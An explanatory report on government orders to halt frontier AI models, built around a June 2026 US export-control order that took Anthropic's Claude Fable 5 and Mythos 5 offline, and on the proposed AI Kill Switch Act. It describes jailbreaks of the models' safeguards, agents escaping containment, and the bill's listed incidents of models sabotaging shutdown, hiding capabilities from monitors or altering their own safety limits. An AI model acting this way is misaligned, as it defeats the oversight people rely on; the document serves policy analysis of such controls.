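# Government orders to halt frontier AI models: playbooks agreed in advance

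## What a halt order is and what can be settled beforehand

A halt order is a government instruction to stop, suspend or restrict a frontier AI model within hours or days. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The orders go mainly to developers (also called labs), the companies that train these models and offer them to users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent such an order to the developer Anthropic, which then took its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The department and Anthropic had no published playbook to follow. A playbook is a plan, agreed before an emergency, that sets out who does what, when, and on what evidence.

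### How people reach a frontier model

What a government can stop depends on where the model runs. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks models by how much access outsiders get, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download. Most people use frontier models with a level of access between these extremes, typing into the developer's own app while the weights stay on a server. Businesses tend to use a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and get replies, so a firm's customers may rely on a model without knowing its name.

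Cloud companies also resell frontier models. When Fable 5 launched, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for (AWS, 2026). Asianet Newsable reported that Microsoft added the model to its Foundry service at the same time. If an order is addressed only to Anthropic, other companies may therefore still need to act to halt the model.

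All these routes run the model on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the host can refuse a request, change the safeguards for all users at once, or end the service. With an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, users can download the file and run it on their own computer or a rented one. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the file down, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined users can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) concludes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the useful time to intervene on open-weight models is before publication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, so a halt on a hosted model may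 withhold a capability only temporarily.

A developer can also lose control of a model it hosts. Thieves could copy the weights of a closed model, though according to the same report there was no confirmed public case as of December 2025. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, might also escape the environment meant to contain it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centres, but warns that tracking down an escaped system could be effectively impossible.

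### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers use safeguards to keep a model from helping with dangerous work. They train the model to refuse, and they add filters that check its inputs and outputs. The legal scholar Oren Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, whose filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

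A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which draw out some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of it. Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it expected that people would eventually find some, and it suspected that no developer could make a model fully resistant. Anthropic had an interest in making that point, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written before the dispute, also found that attackers were still getting past safeguards at a high rate.

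Reports of jailbroken frontier models are close to routine. An official deciding whether to act needs to know how much help the model gives once jailbroken, and whether other models give the same help without a jailbreak.

### What separates a halt order from its neighbours

Legislators and journalists like the phrase "kill switch", which conflates an instruction with the means of carrying it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses it for the means, and describes switches that can operate at many levels and be narrow or broad at each. For example, an engineer might block one internet address or many, or disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre. A halt order is the instruction to use such a switch, and it need not require a full shutdown. The possible measures range from slowing a model down, through blocking one function or one group of users, to switching it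 off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the US Congress, lists most of them.

A pre-release review takes place before the public has the model, so if it overruns, the launch is late. Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers ahead of a broader release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). A halt order, by contrast, interrupts a service that people are already using. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

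Supporters of a halt power often cite the more familiar power to order product recalls, which US agencies use for contaminated food and defective cars. But a recalled car usually stays on the road until its owner brings it in, whereas a hosted model can become unavailable to all its users at once. Grounding aircraft is a closer comparison. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator issued an emergency order grounding two Boeing 737 models. Perez counts this order among the older law of stopping.

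A developer can also withdraw a model by its own decision and bring it back whenever it likes. Perez found no frontier developer whose published safety framework provides for halting a model already running. In practice, a company's choice can be hard to distinguish from a government's order. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest in June 2026 because the government asked it to, although the request rested on voluntary agreements with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Anthropic's shutdown was partly ordered and partly chosen. The government barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic extended the ban to everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A playbook would have to state whether an urgent request from an official counts as an order, since a developer may feel unable to refuse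 either.

### The questions a playbook answers

Perez reduces the design of any stop to four questions: what people can technically interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. In an emergency, these questions come up in a rough sequence and under time pressure. A halt order also raises separate questions about giving notice and ending the order.

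1. What did someone report, and to whom? A warning can come from a researcher, a customer, a competitor or the developer itself. The playbook names an escalation channel, the people and lines of contact through which a warning or an order passes to those who can decide. It may also set a reporting deadline, the time a developer has to tell the government of an incident.

2. What evidence suffices? Anthropic wrote in June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The two sides can settle in advance what kind of finding justifies an order, in what form the government must present it, and which experts check it.

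3. Who gives the order? The answer is a named official acting under a named law, together with anyone that official has to consult first.

4. How much notice does the developer get? The notice window is the time between telling the developer of an order and the moment the developer must carry it out. It runs in the opposite direction to a reporting deadline, which limits how long a company may keep the government waiting. Maldonado would use the window for repairs: the government discloses the jailbreak in confidence, the company gets a fixed time to patch its safeguards and verify the fix, and regulators go further only if that fails.

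5. What does the order cover? Its scope is the set of models, functions, users, places and hosting companies that it reaches.

6. How do the companies carry it out? Feldgoise and colleagues ask which intervention would stop the incident with the least disruption, who controls it, how to reach that party, and how to verify the result. The party in control may not be the developer. Speed can do damage as well. Perez gives the case of chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the very release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the process down in stages.

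7. What ends it? Reversal criteria are the conditions under which the government eases or lifts an order, or lets it expire. When Anthropic's models came back, Maldonado observes, neither side published a standard showing what had satisfied the government.

The answers depend on one another. Evidence far too thin to justify a worldwide shutdown with no end date might still justify blocking one function for two days. And if a developer can only stop a model for everyone at once, a narrow order will have the same effect as a broad one.

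### Why settle them early

Ted Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complained that in June Washington had nothing between "do nothing" and "a shutdown felt around the world". Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was arguing for a bill he sponsors, the AI Kill Switch Act, but he describes a plausible mechanism, in which officials in a hurry use the legal tool they already have. In June that tool was export control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive items to foreigners, so the order was a ban on foreigners, whether or not nationality had much to do with the danger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear.

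Lieu's complaint is somewhat overstated. The order as written required much less than a worldwide shutdown, but it led to one because Anthropic could not carry it out more narrowly. Maldonado also takes Mythos 5's later return to roughly 100 vetted US institutions as proof that narrower options existed. This is partial proof at best, since the two sides needed two and a half weeks to negotiate that return. A restriction that takes weeks to work out is of little use on the first evening unless someone has worked it out beforehand.

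A developer that knows an order may require it to separate users by country or switch off one function can also build the means to do so and rehearse them. Its customers can line up a second supplier. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), nothing currently requires a US developer even to keep a working means of intervention. The law elsewhere gives limited guidance. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

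Perez also offers some evidence that unclear authority gets in the way of stopping harmful systems. He had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring where a stop was possible, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. With physical and autonomous systems, the technical means to intervene was usually missing. These incidents range from fake videos to robots, so they are only loose evidence about emergencies at frontier developers.

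### The doubt

An agreed procedure may also make the power to halt a model easier to use. Today an official has to find a statute that fits, draft the order from scratch and defend the improvisation afterwards, and a colleague may object at each step. With a standard form, a phone list and a tested off switch, the same order might take an afternoon.

Published criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act comes close to this worry but doesn't quite state it. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that the bill gives the responsible agency too much discretion, that it will make foreign governments hesitate to run American AI agents, and that attackers could exploit a built-in off switch. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with guaranteed government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers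 found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. The comparison seems weaker for hosted models, because a host can already turn off its own service, as Anthropic did. It would be stronger for a switch that the government could operate from outside.

The government issued its June order even though it had no procedure for doing so. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who called the improvised order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Still, we can't tell from one order how often officials would halt models if doing so became simple. People may also fail to use a stop mechanism that is available. Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked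 stop button. He died ten days later. Officials with a legal duty to act are in a different position from passers-by, so the case is weak evidence of how they would behave.

A playbook's effect probably depends largely on which of the seven questions the two sides settle. Agreeing only on whom to call and how to shut the model off would do little more than make halts faster. A playbook that also specified the evidence an order requires and the conditions for restoring the model would give a developer grounds to contest a bad order, provided that something binds officials to follow the playbook.

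## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had switched both off by about 10 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Documents establish only a small part of what happened in between. Anthropic published a statement on the night of the shutdown and a longer account on 30 June. The Commerce Department had not published its letter four days after sending it, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy and at least one outside lawyer read it. A few people spoke on the record, notably David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who gave the administration's version on X. Almost everything else comes from officials and company insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously. The two sides were still negotiating at the time, and each had an incentive to make the other look unreasonable.

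### Relations before the release

Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026, Politico) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March because the company refused to let it use Anthropic's tools for domestic mass surveillance and in autonomous weapons. Relations improved in April, when Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to a small group of companies under Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

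Anthropic and the government then fell out over who was in the programme, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on a Washington Post report. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 further organisations, but the company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

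Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this affair, about two weeks before the order. A person close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had cut off the telecoms firm without any such threat. If the White House is right, Anthropic knew before 12 June that officials were considering export controls, though the complaint then was about Mythos's customers, not Fable 5's safeguards.

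The government also knew that Fable 5 was coming. It was among the testers who, by Anthropic's count, spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the 9 June date several times and heard no objection. Two days after that story, Anthropic was claiming it had explicit approval. The public record doesn't show which account is right. The executive order of 2 June had only called for a voluntary framework, so officials had no settled procedure for approving a release. They may have stayed silent because they consented, or only because nobody was obliged to answer.

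### From Amazon to the Treasury

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and resells its models. After the launch, Amazon's researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

The finding reached the White House on Thursday 11 June, but accounts differ on how. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and that they told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He spoke to Bessent the same day. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Both accounts may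 be partly true if that request came from the officials on the first call. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request or on its own initiative.

At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them or describe what they reported. Anthropic believed the government had received a single potential jailbreak. The other companies may have reported separate findings that Anthropic apparently did not hear about, or they may have repeated Amazon's, in which case officials may have mistaken repeated reports of one finding for independent evidence.

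Bessent was a reasonable choice, since he had been leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted attacks could endanger the financial system. Jassy also expressed concern to Bessent about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models, but the order that followed applied to only one developer.

### Friday 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other senior officials to discuss what to do. Bessent joined remotely on his way to an event in Houston. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and that officials felt they had "proof". The NSA could have had little more than a day to review the findings, because Jassy had raised the matter only on Thursday. None of the reporters' sources mentions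 CAISI, the government's own testers, taking part that day.

After the meeting, officials tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They say they heard he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime.

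An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The caller gave no further details.

Amodei had three calls that day with a changing group of about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and, at times, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls. Amodei assumed there had been a misunderstanding. He argued that Amazon's jailbreak was narrow and so carried much less risk than a universal one. The officials wanted him to withdraw the model and work with the government on the weakness. He asked for more time and information, and did not commit to withdrawing the model. A senior White House official said Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

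Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm the company had taken both models offline for all customers, while its other models stayed available.

### The letter

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence from his department before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter, reported these terms in *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic described the letter as a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no licence on Friday evening, so the two descriptions had the same effect at that point. But a licence requirement implies that the company could apply for one, which Anthropic's summary omits.

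Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read the letter a few days later. *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* (Bullock, 2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter that consisted mostly of references to export control law. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company that a named item now needs an export licence. Lutnick did not explain the danger in any detail. On the night of the order, after an afternoon of calls, Anthropic was still partly guessing at the reason. It wrote that it had reviewed a report which it "believed" to be the basis of the order.

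Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, access ended for everyone.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials intended this result and used export controls knowing the company would have to shut the models down. A Wall Street Journal reporter's post, which the aggregator Backlist reproduced, supports this reading. When Amodei learned of the ban on foreign use, he told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The post doesn't say who passed on the exchange. But by their own account, officials had already spent hours that day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model from everybody, so the ban on foreigners looks like the nearest legal route to that result.

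### How much notice Anthropic had

Many reports say that Anthropic had a 90-minute deadline. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), for example, attributes the figure to "sources familiar". Where reporters identify which side a source was on, the figure comes from people close to Anthropic, and it could come from one person who talked to several newsrooms. Neither of Anthropic's published accounts mentions a deadline. The reports also disagree on who set it. Herrera and Nolan attribute it to the Commerce Department, while Cai and Haslett's source attributed it to the White House.

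"Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," a senior White House official told Cai and Haslett. After the story appeared, a person close to Anthropic disputed this, saying there had been no begging or asking, "just a declared 90 minute deadline".

The timings make these claims easier to reconcile than the people making them suggest. Ninety minutes from 1 pm would have ended at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, so the 90 minutes cannot have been the notice period in the written order. It seems to have been a spoken demand, made before the government had issued any legal instrument, and the two sides kept talking after the time ran out. An official and someone at Anthropic could therefore honestly describe the period from 1 pm to 5:21 pm differently, the first as hours of asking and the second as an ultimatum. The written order gave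 no notice. Anthropic says it took effect immediately, and the company needed more than four and a half hours to carry it out.

The accounts still conflict in places. One official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours "early Friday", which is hard to reconcile with a first request around noon unless the earlier conversations were with other people at the company. The order of events is also disputed. This probably matters more than the number of minutes, because it determines whether Amodei still had a chance to prevent the decision or was arguing against one already made. Axios's Anthropic source says Amodei talked with officials after the government had told the company that it would impose export controls. Officials say the talks came first and the controls followed when the talks failed.

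Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asked when and through what channel the government first raised its concerns, whether it had asked Anthropic to pause or repair the model voluntarily, and how much time passed before the formal order. The members requested a reply by 26 June. They relied on press accounts and conversations with experts, and had to ask Lutnick to confirm what kind of letter he had sent.

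### Two accounts of a refusal

The administration blames Anthropic for the order. Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he refused. By the administration's account, it then imposed the controls reluctantly. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes Sacks's charge that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Unnamed officials added that the company at first flatly refused. One said they were baffled that Amodei, whom they had heard compare the dangers of his technology to a nuclear bomb, would not take the model down to deal with a known weakness.

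Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, and that this did not justify recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She is one of the few named experts in this story who had seen the evidence, though Anthropic showed it to her.

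The company also objected to the procedure. In its statement that night, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said that this action did not meet that standard. Rozenshtein points out that Amodei had already called for such a power in an essay earlier that month, to be used in light of third-party assessment and with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

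The two sides agree on a good deal. Both say Amodei disputed how serious the jailbreak was, and neither says he offered to take the model down that afternoon. They disagree about whether asking for time and details amounts to refusing. Anthropic has the stronger argument on one point. Sacks describes a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, but withdrawal was the only thing the company could have done quickly that Friday afternoon, because its eventual repair, a newly trained filter, was ready only later in June. The officials also have a point, since Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 for a weekend while its engineers looked at the evidence, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it offered to. The complaint that the government gave no details is also more accurate about the 1 pm call and the letter than about the whole afternoon, since Amodei evidently knew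 enough about the bypass to argue that it was narrow.

The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, one person familiar with the matter told Albergotti. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House found out. Because the claim rests on a single unnamed source, it is at most a lead. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. The suspicion may be a version of the earlier dispute over the Korean telecoms firm, or something separate.

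The purpose of the order was uncertain, and Anthropic could not tell from the letter which problem it had to solve. Sacks said that Fable 5 could return to general release once Anthropic repaired its safeguards. But an official quoted by Axios, and cited in Transformer, said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. Anthropic could train a better filter, but it could not patch the government's computers, and neither step would address a third possible concern, a customer with ties to China.

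### What was missing

Measured against the seven questions of a playbook, the case had these gaps:

1. **Report:** nobody had named an office to receive such a warning, so it travelled through a chief executive's phone calls.
2. **Evidence:** the government had published no threshold for acting, and it gave Anthropic no written account of the danger.
3. **Authority:** the White House, the Treasury and Commerce all pressed Anthropic, with no published rule on which of them decided.
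4. **Notice:** the two sides had agreed no notice window, and the written order took effect on arrival.
5. **Scope:** officials had no ready measure aimed at the reported weakness.
6. **Execution:** Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones.
7. **End:** six days later, members of Congress were still asking what would restore access and who would decide.

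## Which laws let a government order a halt

Congress has never passed a law specifically for halting AI models, so Lutnick used an export law in June. A House bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a specific power to halt them. The European Commission has had such a power since August 2026, and California's governor wants one for his state. These powers differ in who can order a halt, what that official must find first, and how a developer can contest the order.

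### Export controls

The Commerce Department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), its main statute for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually adds an item to its control list by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. An "is informed" letter like Lutnick's goes privately to one company and takes effect without a published rule or a comment period.

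Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and broader public restrictions often follow. The June letter, which Just Security called unprecedented in its breadth, covered every foreign customer of two products that had faced no export restrictions until that evening.

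*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reports that Lutnick cited two provisions. The first regulates military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The essay finds this an odd basis for a ban on all foreign nationals, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits a worldwide ban better, but it depends on how important the technology is, so repairing a faulty safeguard would not obviously remove the grounds for the control.

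### Whether a chat is an export

Even if Commerce may control a model, it can require a licence only for exports. These include sending a controlled item abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. For example, if an engineer in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague, the law treats this as an export to France. Lutnick's letter invoked both kinds. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein set out three things that Commerce might be controlling.

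The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

Commerce could instead control what the model writes. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a piece of attack software is a controlled item, a reply that helps someone build it may count as technology, and the user has plainly received it. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention particular replies or the controlled items they might help with. This reading also supports a total ban only if the model's filters fail to block the dangerous replies, which was the point in dispute that Friday.

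The third possibility, which Rozenshtein doubts, is that any foreign use of the model counts as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software online, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered remote access, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle a doubt about existing law.

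The Harvard essay reaches a similar view based on how BIS interprets the word "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology to the viewer, and that merely potential access is not a release either. BIS has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

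Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself often warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. The essay counters that the regulations leave object code, the version of software that a computer runs, out of the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Distillation is a real concern, but it would justify limits on bulk querying much more readily than a ban that also applied to a tourist in Chicago asking one question.

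Anthropic might also have used an exception for software that is already widely disseminated, which the essay calls a plausible way out. But this exception fits poorly with the argument about release, because if no user ever receives the model, it is hard to say Anthropic has disseminated it.

Other federal powers aren't much better suited to ordering a halt. The Biden administration created a control-list entry for model weights, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Treasury could try sanctions law, which covers a wider range of dealings and already applies to some cloud services for Russia. But the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's replies, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

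A developer has few ways to contest such a letter in court. ECRA exempts decisions made under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The remaining claims are mainly that the order is unconstitutional or that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a hosted model is not a release and that Fable's output is informational material. Anthropic's models became available again about a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

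The government could therefore use the same legal theory in another letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, expects such decisions to accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody debated. He also points out that the June order left open what Commerce has to find. Commerce might ask whether a model materially adds to what an adversary can already do, or it might treat a sensitive capability as enough, even if other models have it too. Almost every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive. Hoefer thinks agencies will gradually adopt the second test because it is easier to administer.

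Rozenshtein concludes that Congress has to provide a framework with real standards and a defined process. Just Security argues that private letters to single companies may be the only tool the Commerce Department has unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. The clauses below come from the 13 July draft that Lieu's office posted. Press accounts of the introduced bill give the same thresholds, reporting deadline and fines.

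The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to order a halt to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. It applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such technology, offers it through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The secretary would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment, then every year.

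The revenue test may have an unintended gap. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means one particular model, no developer would be covered for a model in the year it launches, when its weaknesses are least understood. DHS would probably read the words as covering all of a company's qualifying models, and it could say so in its first rule. The same test might also cover a cloud company that resells a frontier model, if it earns enough revenue from it. A developer that only publishes weights for download seems to fall outside the definition, because it hosts nothing.

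The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
2. The technology does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The technology conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
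4. A loss-of-control scenario occurs, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples are a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during other structured testing.

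Covered companies would have to be able, at any time, to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. When writing its rules, DHS would have to consider also requiring graduated measures, including a way to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

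Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must then, as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and the system's operating data, tell operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. DHS checks compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review. It also sends Congress a report on the incident and the actions ordered, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

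A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to decide, and the petition fails if no answer comes by then. A company could therefore spend a week offline and lose without being given a reason.

The company has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The bill does not specify how closely the court should examine the secretary's judgment or provide for a faster hearing, which a developer losing customers would presumably want. Under ordinary appellate rules, the company could still ask the court to suspend the order during the case.

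Ordinary violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency section up to $20 million a day. DHS could impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, and would weigh factors such as good faith and whether the company reported the violation itself. A minor breach or technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery would not count as a violation. The secretary could also subpoena documents and testimony, or refer a case to the Attorney General, who could sue.

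### Whether the June jailbreak would have qualified

The jailbreak that Amazon found probably doesn't fit any of the bill's categories. Nobody died because of it, and no one has reported any economic damage. The model did not hide anything or resist being shut down. The government would have to argue that the model had disobeyed its developer in a "high-stakes context", which is part of the fourth category. But that category requires a model to pursue a goal of its own, or at least one that neither the developer nor the operator intended, and a jailbroken model is usually doing what its user asked. Amazon's work also looks much like structured testing, which the bill excludes.

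Lieu described the bill to Reuters as a response to a model that has "gone rogue" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*), and the bill's list of incidents reflects that concern. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), which opposes the bill, traces it to science fiction scenarios in which an AI locks out its human controllers. The list largely excludes misuse by people unless it causes conduct the developer did not intend and reaches the thresholds for deaths or damage. If a criminal group were using a jailbroken model to prepare attacks, DHS might therefore have to wait until the harm occurred before it could act.

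The bill's graduated measures are meant for cases where there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. But this phrase appears in the clause on what companies must be technically able to do, and the clause on emergency orders requires an incident that has already happened. If the sponsors wanted DHS to be able to act on a credible warning, the phrase should have been in the clause on emergency orders.

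The bill may not cover even the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The testing exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment" and an agent that has reached another company's servers is no longer in one. It is harder to argue that the bill covers an unreleased model.

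The bill mostly does not address the matters that caused the most trouble in June. It sets no notice window. The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to preserving data, telling users and confirming compliance, but the bill sets no separate time for carrying out the order itself. It has no expiry date and no standard for lifting an order, so a developer would not know what it had to repair or prove. Because the bill amends only the Homeland Security Act, it leaves Commerce's export powers unchanged, and officials with a finding too weak for a DHS order could still send an "is informed" letter.

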